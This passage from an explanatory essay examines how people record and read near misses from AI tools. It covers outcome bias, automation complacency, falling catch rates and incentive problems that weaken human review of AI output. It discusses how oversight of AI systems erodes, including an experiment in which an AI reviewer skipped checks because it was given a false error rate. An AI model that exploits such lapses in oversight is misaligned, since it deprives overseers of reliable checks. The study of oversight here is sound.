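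With AI tools, the premise that near misses and harmful errors share causes is safest for errors of the same kind. If a tool invents two citations and a lawyer catches only one, the tool probably produced both in the same way, so the caught citation is good evidence about how the other arose. It is weaker evidence about why the lawyer missed the other, because harm also requires a failure to stop the error, and that failure did not occur in a near miss that a reviewer caught. The premise is much weaker across different kinds of error. A hundred corrected dates in letters are poor evidence of whether an agent will delete a database, just as a hundred strained backs are poor evidence of the risk of electrocution.

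### Which near misses reach the record

The third premise is the weakest. A near miss enters the record only if somebody notices it and the log or a person preserves it. The record would be biased even if everyone reported every error they noticed, including their own, because some errors are much easier to notice than others.

Suppose a drafting tool invents ten citations and omits ten relevant precedents. Reviewers catch nine of the invented citations but only one of the omissions, which are much harder to spot. The log contains only the errors they caught, so a manager who reads it would naturally spend the budget on checking citations. But omissions are half of all the errors and nine of the ten that reviewers missed, and the missed errors are the ones more likely to cause harm.

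Wright's data contain a different bias. She recorded an average of 4.6 causes for each incident involving death or injury and 2.9 for each near miss. Near misses may really have fewer causes, but it is at least as likely that investigators look harder when someone has been hurt, so Wright compared shares of causes instead of raw numbers.

Automatic records don't depend on users remembering or choosing to report near misses. When software blocks an agent's command, it can log the event itself. But the software will also miss some harmful commands, and those will look like ordinary uses in the log.

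### Estimating how close each event came to harm

A simple total gives every near miss the same weight, although some come far closer to disaster than others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with this by estimating how likely each event at a nuclear power plant was to end in damage to the reactor core. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident also called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience.

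NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plants have to report certain events, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of them as unimportant. For the rest, analysts adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened. If an event such as a loss of outside power set off an emergency, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, allowing for further failures that could have occurred but did not. If a plant found broken equipment before needing it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

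The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 1996 a storm cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, and operators needed nearly two and a half hours to get power from an emergency generator to one of the essential circuits. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. It estimated 6 in 1,000 for faults discovered at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, which included cracks and other deterioration at the top of the reactor vessel. No emergency had occurred at Davis-Besse, so the faults would be called a hazard in the terms used for AI tools, but they were more dangerous than many near misses.

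A simple count of precursors can be a misleading measure of risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each of those two was nearly 70 times as dangerous as each of the others. If the industry had prevented half of the other 72, the count would have fallen by almost half, but the total risk would have fallen by less than a fifth.

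Hunter also finds no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors and takes this as a sign that the industry's safety programmes work. That inference is reasonable for the total number of precursors, but the most important group contains only two events. A true average of six per decade would still produce two or fewer events in about 6% of decades, so the test could easily miss a large change in this group.

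AI users can apply the central idea without the elaborate models. After a near miss, they can list the protections that still stood between the error and the harm, and estimate how likely each was to fail. Suppose an agent tries to delete customer records. A classifier stops 9 in 10 such commands, and a backup would restore the data 19 times in 20. If the two fail independently, the attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a permanent loss. But if the backup had been broken unnoticed for a week, the chance was 1 in 10. The log entry for the blocked command would look the same in both cases, even though the second attempt was twenty times as likely to cause a permanent loss. The NRC looks specifically for overlaps like this, where two systems are out of action at the same time.

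The weak point is the probability estimates. The NRC has a model of each plant, a second analyst checks each evaluation, and for every precursor the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment. An office estimating the chance that a tired reviewer will miss a wrong figure has nothing comparable. Its estimates may be good enough to rank near misses, but they are hardly good enough to calculate a total risk.

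### Why a falling count can mean more danger

Even a carefully graded list of near misses does not show whether a tool is becoming safer, because the number recorded depends on the reviewers as well as the tool.

Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 uses, all serious enough to record. At a catch rate of 0.8, reviewers catch 16 errors, which are logged as near misses, and 4 escape. If the catch rate drops to 0.2, perhaps because months of good results have made people less careful, reviewers catch 4 and 16 escape. The log then shows a quarter as many near misses, while four times as many errors reach clients, courts or live systems. Some of the errors that escape will do no harm, by luck, but they won't be in the log because nobody has noticed them.

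The count may also have fallen from 16 to 4 because the tool improved or because people are using it less.

| What happened | Uses | Errors | Catch rate | Near misses in the log | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| The tool makes fewer errors | 1,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| People use the tool less | 250 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |

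A near-miss count can't be interpreted without the number of uses and the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The number of uses shows whether a lower count reflects a drop in use, since 4 near misses in 250 uses is the same rate as 16 in 1,000. If there are 4 near misses in 1,000 uses instead, the tool may have improved or reviewers may have become less careful. To tell which, the manager can estimate the error rate by dividing the number of near misses by the number of uses multiplied by the catch rate. The estimate is 4/(1,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%, if reviewers catch 80% of errors, and 4/(1,000 × 0.2), or 2%, if they catch 20%.

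Wei and Heim cite research for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events. That holds when people reduce the underlying errors, but a manager can lower the count just by giving reviewers less time to catch errors. A rising count is ambiguous too, because people may be making more errors or reviewers may be catching more of them.

Small counts also vary by chance. If an office should expect 4 near misses a month, it will see 1 or none in about 9% of months even if nothing has changed. An error rate calculated from only 4 near misses is imprecise. With a catch rate of 0.2, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 4.6%.

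A low catch rate will eventually lead to harm that reveals it, but this may take a long time. If one in ten missed errors does harm, the office whose reviewers missed 16 errors still has nearly a one in five chance of completing all 1,000 uses without harm.

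## Why near misses are often read as proof of safety

Missed errors can stay harmless for a long time, and the errors people notice can mislead them too. If a reviewer spots a wrong figure minutes before a report goes to a client, one colleague may conclude that the tool nearly caused serious harm, and another that the checks work. In experiments, people tend to draw the reassuring conclusion, largely because the event ended well.

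### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge has all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The classic experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

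The students knew the odds, so the difference is hard to explain by hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was after learning it. But the students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

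Most of these people thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). The size of that gap is uncertain because the group is so small, but the result suggests that telling reviewers to ignore the outcome will not be enough.

The bias may not affect every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect people's judgements of how ethical a decision was. There is better evidence that outcomes affect judgements of how good a decision was, which is the judgement someone reviewing a near miss usually has to make.

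Baron and Hershey accept that someone who doesn't know what a decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint that the decision was poor. A manager who doesn't know how carefully a lawyer read a draft is in that position. If the log shows what the lawyer checked and what the tool displayed, the manager has less need to guess from the result.

### Near misses rated as successes

A near miss looks like a success if it is judged only by its result. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure, or a failed mission. Both groups made the mistake of giving the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but gave significantly different ratings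 after a failure.

Dillon and Tinsley then studied how people act after learning of a near miss. In one experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. Across this second set of studies, people with the near-miss information chose riskier options than people without it.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering the probability they put on failure. Their greater comfort therefore need not come from a sensible revision of the risk, even though an event that ends well is some evidence of safety. A developer might still believe that 1 in 500 of an agent's commands is dangerous, yet feel more comfortable leaving the agent unattended because the last dangerous command did no damage. If so, showing that developer the error rate again would change little, because the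 developer already accepts it.

These participants rated managers and made choices about projects, so applying the results to AI tools requires an inference. That inference seems safe because the explanation does not depend on what kind of system nearly failed.

### "It held" or "it almost failed"

Some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue that the effect depends on whether people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. They tested this on people with varying expertise, using decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster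 that almost happened counteracted this.

The researchers call a near miss resilient when people interpret it as "it held" and vulnerable when they interpret it as "it almost failed". The labels don't depend on what prevented the harm, so people can read even a purely lucky escape as resilience. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a house that a chance arrangement of trees saves from a mudslide. The owner could take that as a sign that mudslides are a serious threat or that the house is safe.

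Details about harm can change how people interpret a near miss. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), some participants learned of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, some learned of one with conspicuous bad news, and some had no such information. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. Its members were also more optimistic in general, although their appetite for risk was no different.

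It is less certain how much good wording can achieve. According to the 2012 study, it encourages more precautions, but Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, writes in *Interpreting Near Misses* that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are only about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss at all. Both can be true if the 2012 comparison is mainly with people who heard the reassuring version. On that reading, a well-worded account of a near miss prevents false comfort but adds little caution. A badly worded one may make colleagues less careful than if they had never heard of the event.

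Sandman also partly defends the people who feel reassured. Safety professionals usually have some idea of how often a given kind of near miss turns into an accident, so for them more near misses mean more danger. Most other people don't know that ratio. If the same thing has gone wrong hundreds of times without harm, they can reasonably infer that it rarely does harm.

The strength of this defence depends on the number of events. Suppose 40 wrong figures have gone out to clients and, as far as anyone can establish, none has done harm. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, we can then say with 95% confidence that less than about 7% of such errors do harm. That is useful, but after a single harmless error the corresponding limit is 95%, which is practically no information. Yet that one error does show that the tool makes this kind of mistake, which its users may not have known. The first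 near miss of a new kind should therefore nearly always leave people more worried than before. Reassurance is reasonable only after many similar events, and only if the stakes are low enough to tolerate the remaining risk.

### Challenger and Columbia

Whole organisations can make the same mistake over several years. Engineers found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights that had returned safely. In January 1986 Challenger launched in cold weather, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died. In 2003 Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch and damaged the heat shield. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) treats those events as near misses that NASA did not recognise.

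The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision in a 1996 book, called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons from past disasters for AI, summarises it as "accepting degraded states as normal when they produce no immediate visible consequences". It happens in small steps: engineers find a departure from the design, the flight lands safely, and the organisation decides that a departure of that size is acceptable. The next departure then looks small against the new standard, even if it would have alarmed everyone under the original one.

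Each step can seem better supported than it is. The shuttle had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last launch. Even if all the flights had been alike, 24 safe returns would have shown only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight. They were even weaker evidence about this launch, because the temperature was below the range for which the boosters were designed.

Not everyone agrees that the risk had come to seem normal. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, urged NASA to postpone because of the cold. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, the NASA manager Larry Mulloy replied by asking whether they wanted to wait until "next April". In a history volume published by NASA (2006), a historian named Brown traces both shuttle accidents to a gap between the managers who controlled the programme and the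 engineers who maintained and analysed the spacecraft. On this view, the engineers read the earlier damage correctly but the managers overruled them.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a string of safe landings makes it harder for a worried engineer to persuade a manager that this time is different. But they suggest different remedies. A better description of past near misses may help if the danger has come to seem normal to everyone, but it probably won't if managers hear the warning and launch anyway. For the second problem, Kroll and colleagues argue that people who object need protected channels and real power to affect decisions.

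Sandman's article gives another reason for caution about the concept. After an accident, investigators search for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, but nobody compiles the irregularities that organisations tolerated without an accident. A company that tolerates a hundred irregularities will look reckless about whichever one eventually causes a disaster. The shuttle cases therefore can't show how often tolerated deviations lead to accidents, though they do show that a series of safe results proves little when conditions change.

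### Which near misses organisations learn from

Airlines are a useful test because they collect near misses more thoroughly than almost any other business and have very few accidents left to learn from. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk of US commercial flying at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the researchers found that airlines improved their procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious.

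When the danger in a near miss was obvious, it was usually because the same thing had caused an accident before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) lists fires on board and ice on the wings among the events that airlines learned from. Airlines paid much less attention to events that had not yet led to an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

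This is partly reasonable. Ice on a wing has a known link to crashes, and an airline cannot investigate everything with equal care. But if it waits for an accident to show which near misses matter, it loses much of the benefit of recording them. The problem is worse with AI tools because they are new, and many of their possible failures have no history of accidents. A law firm already knows that invented citations lead to trouble in court. It has much less evidence about how serious it is when an agent sends a draft to the wrong internal folder, even though the next such mistake might send the draft to the opposing side.

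Problems can also go unnoticed because they are common. Madsen, quoted in *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), advises airlines to look at events they once considered unacceptable but now accept as normal because they happen so often. An office could do the same by comparing the AI errors its staff reported in the first month with those they now correct without comment.

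Organisations can get better at recognising near misses. Madsen also studied two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights, and BYU News reports that staff were more likely to report near misses when the agency put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the project's importance. This is a correlation, and other changes at NASA could explain some of it. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) provides experimental evidence that short messages from the organisation led both MBA students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically.

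Software companies seem to be well behind the airlines in studying near misses. In *You're missing your near misses* (2025), the engineer who writes Surfing Complexity would bet that no technology company puts as much effort into a near miss as into a real incident, and had not heard of one that holds near-miss reviews. This is one person's impression, but the engineer gives a convincing reason for it. There are too many near misses to investigate them all fully, and a company can't pick out the important ones by the damage they did, because near misses do no damage.

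### Writing down what nearly happened

A near miss leaves no damage to assess, so people can grade it by estimating the harm it would likely have caused. The person who records the event should therefore state what would probably have happened without the last safeguard or luck. Readers will then be less likely to take a harmless result as proof of safety.

Suppose an accounts office uses an AI tool to prepare payments to suppliers, and the tool enters a wrong account number. An entry in the log might read:

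> The tool entered a wrong account number on a payment of £48,000. A clerk noticed the error before the payment run and corrected it, so no money was lost.

Someone else could record the same event like this:

> The tool entered a wrong account number on a payment of £48,000. Two people approved the payment without noticing. A clerk saw the error only because she had discussed the supplier's bank details on the phone that morning. No later check compares account numbers, so without that call the money would have gone to a stranger's account at 4 p.m., and we might not have recovered it.

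Every sentence in the first entry is true, but a manager who reads it will probably conclude that the office's checks work. The second entry shows that the checks failed and that a phone call saved the money. It also points to a remedy, an automatic comparison of each account number with the supplier's file. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* similarly distinguishes solving the immediate problem from dealing with its cause, and holds that only the latter reduces future risk. Correcting the account number solves the immediate problem, and the first entry gives nobody a reason to deal with the cause.

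The advice still applies when a planned safeguard stops the error. If software blocks an agent's command to delete customer orders, the entry should credit the safeguard, then record what the command would have deleted and whether a backup existed. Sandman recommends playing down how well people coped. That may be good advice for a safety talk, but it is bad advice for a log, because people will later use the entries to judge how well the safeguards work, and hiding a success distorts that judgement as much as hiding a failure.

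Writers can also exaggerate what nearly happened. An entry should estimate only the probable result and keep that estimate separate from the observed facts, so that a reader can disagree with it. In the payment example, the entry should record the wrong number and the two approvals as facts, and the failure to recover the money only as a possibility.

The person writing a log entry knows that the event ended harmlessly, and Aiyer and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge affects even people who try to disregard it. For serious events, an office could give a second person the account only up to the moment before the error was stopped, and ask how bad the likely result would have been. If that person grades the event as much more severe than the writer did, the harmless ending has probably influenced the writer, and the two should agree on a grade before the entry is final.

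## How a run of good outputs leads to over-trust

Most uses of a good AI tool do not produce even a near miss. The draft is sound or the command does what the developer wanted, and the reviewer spends several minutes checking and finds nothing wrong. After many such reviews, people tend to check less, which is sometimes reasonable.

### When checking less is justified

Suppose careful checks show that a new version of a tool has cut the error rate in a firm's contract summaries from 10% to 1%. A reviewer who now reads each summary more quickly is relying on the tool more, and the evidence supports that. A second reviewer, at a firm that still has the old version, speeds up by the same amount because the last fifty summaries looked fine, although she only skimmed most of them. Only the second reviewer over-trusts the tool, even though both behave the same way.

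People over-trust a tool when they have reduced their checking by more than the evidence about its error rate justifies, given the stakes. That evidence has to come from properly checked outputs on the same kind of task.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a tool and how much reliance is warranted. In their account, each satisfactory use increases people's reliance, while the reliance that independent evidence would support grows more slowly and depends on the context. Severe failures could close the gap but are too rare, and people may first notice it in a case with serious consequences. This account is plausible but only conceptual, since the paper is a perspective piece and its graph of the widening gap is a sketch without measurements. Evidence that reliance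 exceeds what is warranted has to come from experiments.

### Attention fades when automation is steady

Habituation is a decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar, uneventful reviews. Automation researchers use a related term, complacency, for monitoring a machine too little when it seems to be working.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability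 noticed substantially fewer of its failures than the others did.

Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor system, so high reliability cannot fully explain the effect. Consistent performance itself seems to dull attention. The effect disappeared when people only had to monitor the system, so a developer who answers email while an agent works is more at risk than one who only watches the agent.

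Those systems failed often by the standards of real equipment. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) came closer to ordinary use by testing whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. It found that as reliability rose, trust went up and monitoring got worse, with severe impairment at realistic levels of reliability. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience and when the displays demanded more thought. An earlier dissertation on the same research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), found that people who reported more trust were poorer monitors overall. That fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but people may also check less because they have learned that they rarely find anything.

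Experiencing a failure can counteract this. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked the diagnosis properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks. In the paper's second experiment, a failure changed participants' behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

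That is encouraging, but users of a very reliable tool seldom get such a lesson. Some participants also seemed to look at information that contradicted the aid without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. So a reviewer who opens the source behind a claim may still miss that the source doesn't support it.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they don't particularly trust the AI. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner.

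In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on the limits of human review, Naito (2026) extends this idea to AI outputs, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Reading a contract differs from searching a picture, so Wolfe's percentages should not be applied to contract review, though the direction of the effect is more likely to hold.

When an AI tool improves, people miss a larger share of its errors but far fewer errors in total. Suppose people search 1,000 pictures for tools. If one picture in ten contains a tool, they would miss 16 of the 100 tools. If only one in a hundred does, they would miss 3 of the 10. The danger is assuming that the catch rate has stayed the same. An office that measured a catch rate of 84% when its AI tool was poor would expect to miss 1 or 2 of the next 10 errors, when it should expect to miss 3.

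### Trust carried over from other tasks

A run of good outputs can also affect how people treat tasks outside that run. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), an economics paper on how people form expectations of AI, starts from the hypothesis that people judge AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. This usually works with a human colleague. Someone who drafts an excellent contract can almost certainly count the days to a deadline, so nobody needs to test that separately. An AI tool's abilities do not follow the same pattern, so good contracts are much weaker evidence that it can count the days correctly.

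An experiment on management consultants shows what can happen when a task looks like the ones a tool does well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task in advance that resembled ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, handled badly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, re-examines the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
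|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it were about 25% faster and did better work, so expecting it to help was reasonable. But Lijo points out that these results do not prove over-trust. Consultants who thought little depended on their answers might have checked just as little even if they had judged the model accurately. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the stakes or tell people the model's error rate on the task.

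Trust can also spread between the stages of a single workflow when users can judge some stages but not others, according to a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves cited in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026). For example, a lawyer might confirm that an AI memo summarises the client's facts correctly and then accept its account of a foreign statute, which she can't assess.

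### Fluent advice and a good record

The polished style of language models gives people another reason to trust them, one that older automation mostly lacked. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this polish for reliability, because models present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of conversation and track record. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned which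 answer was right after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

When the adviser was wrong in that fifth conversation, 96% of students adopted its answer if its record had been perfect, and 71% if it had been mixed. These figures come from only 24 and 21 students. The fifth question was also one the student had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. An expert reviewing familiar work would therefore probably adopt a wrong answer much less often.

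The explanations did not help students tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all three groups, students' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The adviser persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later experiment, conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

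Jones and colleagues conclude from four experiments that reliance tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. If so, a run of good outputs causes much of its harm by giving people no reason to lower the trust they started with. It is less clear that good outputs also build trust, although the first experiment seems to show this: the always-correct adviser persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. People also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more.

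Results without feedback are more worrying for ordinary use. When students did not learn the correct answers, they followed a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, they followed the wrong adviser 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time. People who get no feedback therefore can't tell a good record from a bad one, so they may believe they have seen a run of good outputs when some were wrong.

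A visible success does not always increase trust in an AI tool. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who sometimes made a mistake that an AI assistant helped to correct. The mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but the corrections did not raise trust in the assistant as much. The order of events may matter too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which a conspicuous error sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it. All of these experiments were short, so they cannot show what happens after months of daily use.

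### The error rate at which checking pays

Judging whether someone checks too little requires some idea of the value of checking. Lijo gives the example of a brief that contains nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes. A wrong figure that gets through takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If the error rate per brief is e and a full check finds every error, checking saves e × 600 minutes on average. The check is worth the time when that saving exceeds 27 minutes, so when e is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

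The error rate above which checking is worthwhile depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 0.45%. If it wastes only one hour, the rate must be above 45%, and hardly any usable tool is that bad. A check that finds only some of the errors saves less time, so it is worthwhile only at a higher error rate.

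The threshold also determines how much evidence someone needs before they stop checking. By the rule of three, about 67 thoroughly checked briefs without an error would put the error rate below the 4.5% threshold with 95% confidence. Poorly checked briefs count for less. After 300 briefs without a known error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.25% if reviewers catch four errors in five, so dropping the full check is sound. If they catch only one in five, the limit is 5%, and dropping the check is over-trust.

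Checking does not have to be all or nothing, and Lijo also models how long a person should keep looking. Suppose a steady reader needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, so that the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Repairing an error costs R minutes if the reader finds it, and c minutes if it escapes. After V minutes, one more minute of reading saves about e × (c − R) × exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes. The reader should stop when this saving falls to one minute, which gives

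V = κ × ln(e × (c − R)/κ).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the formula gives these results:

| Error rate | Best reading time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

A reviewer who responds correctly to a better tool will thus catch a smaller share of its errors. A falling catch rate therefore proves over-trust only if it has fallen further than the tool's improvement can justify. The exact numbers and the formula for the best reading time depend on the assumed pattern of search. Under other patterns, a person who underestimates the error rate will still never check more than a well-informed one.

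The model also shows that overestimating a tool's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. A reader who thinks a tool with a 10% error rate is ten times as reliable as it is will appear to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors produce a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reader who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. This is a good reason to compare the threshold with the upper limit on the error rate, although the true rate is probably lower.

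Lijo tested part of this account on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results do not directly show how people behave. The software gave the reviewer the costs from the nine-figure example and an error rate for the drafts. When that rate was accurate, the reviewer usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more. In another test, the software told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained an error, when 30% did. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

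The failure came from the false record, not the reviewer's decision to skip the check, which was right given a reported error rate of 3%, below the threshold. A warning to treat the record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. An accurate error rate may help people less than it would help this model, because Manzey and colleagues' participants sometimes failed even after looking.

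A decision to stop checking a tool's output may be reasonable at first, but an update or a different kind of task can later raise the error rate. Someone who checks nothing will not notice the change. Continuing to check a random sample, perhaps one draft in twenty, takes little time and keeps the estimate of the error rate current.

### Why vigilance costs more as tools improve

So far the calculation has assumed that the person who spends time checking also bears the loss from an escaped error. In a company, the reviewer does the checking, but the employer or a client usually bears most of the loss. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, argue that this makes supervision harder to sustain as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument.

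In an invented example, careful review of a draft takes effort worth £5 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. Each missed error costs the firm £10,000. The firm cannot see how carefully reviewers read, so it pays a bonus for each draft that turns out to be correct. Careful reading changes the outcome only when the tool has made an error and the reviewer catches it. If e is the probability that a draft contains an error, this happens with probability 0.8e, so the bonus must be at least £5/(0.8e) to make the effort worthwhile.

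At an error rate of 5%, the bonus has to be £125 and careful review saves the firm an average of £400 per draft, so the firm gains by paying. At 0.5%, the bonus has to be £1,250, and the firm would pay it on nearly every draft because nearly every draft is correct. Since it now saves only £40 per draft, the firm will give up careful review, even though £40 is eight times what the effort costs the reviewer. The firm could recover the money by cutting basic pay, but then a single missed error would cost the reviewer a very large sum, which few people would accept.

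*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of worker effort grows without limit as the tool's error rate approaches zero. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers' mistaken beliefs about a tool affect how much effort they put in, and so whether a better tool improves joint results.

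According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms in this position may delay adopting a better tool, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. It suggests that a more attractive option is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check for errors.

These results come from economic models, not measurements of reviewers. Many lawyers and engineers check work out of professional duty or fear of disgrace, which the models largely leave out. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The simulator experiments make that plausible, though none tested professional norms. The argument is also weaker if an employer can observe checking directly, for example by planting errors, because pay then no longer has to depend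 on real errors, which are rare.

Employers can reduce checking more directly by allowing less time for it. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. An employer who sees reviewers checking AI output less should therefore rule out a heavier workload before concluding that they trust the tool more.

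### Do experienced users over-trust a coding agent?

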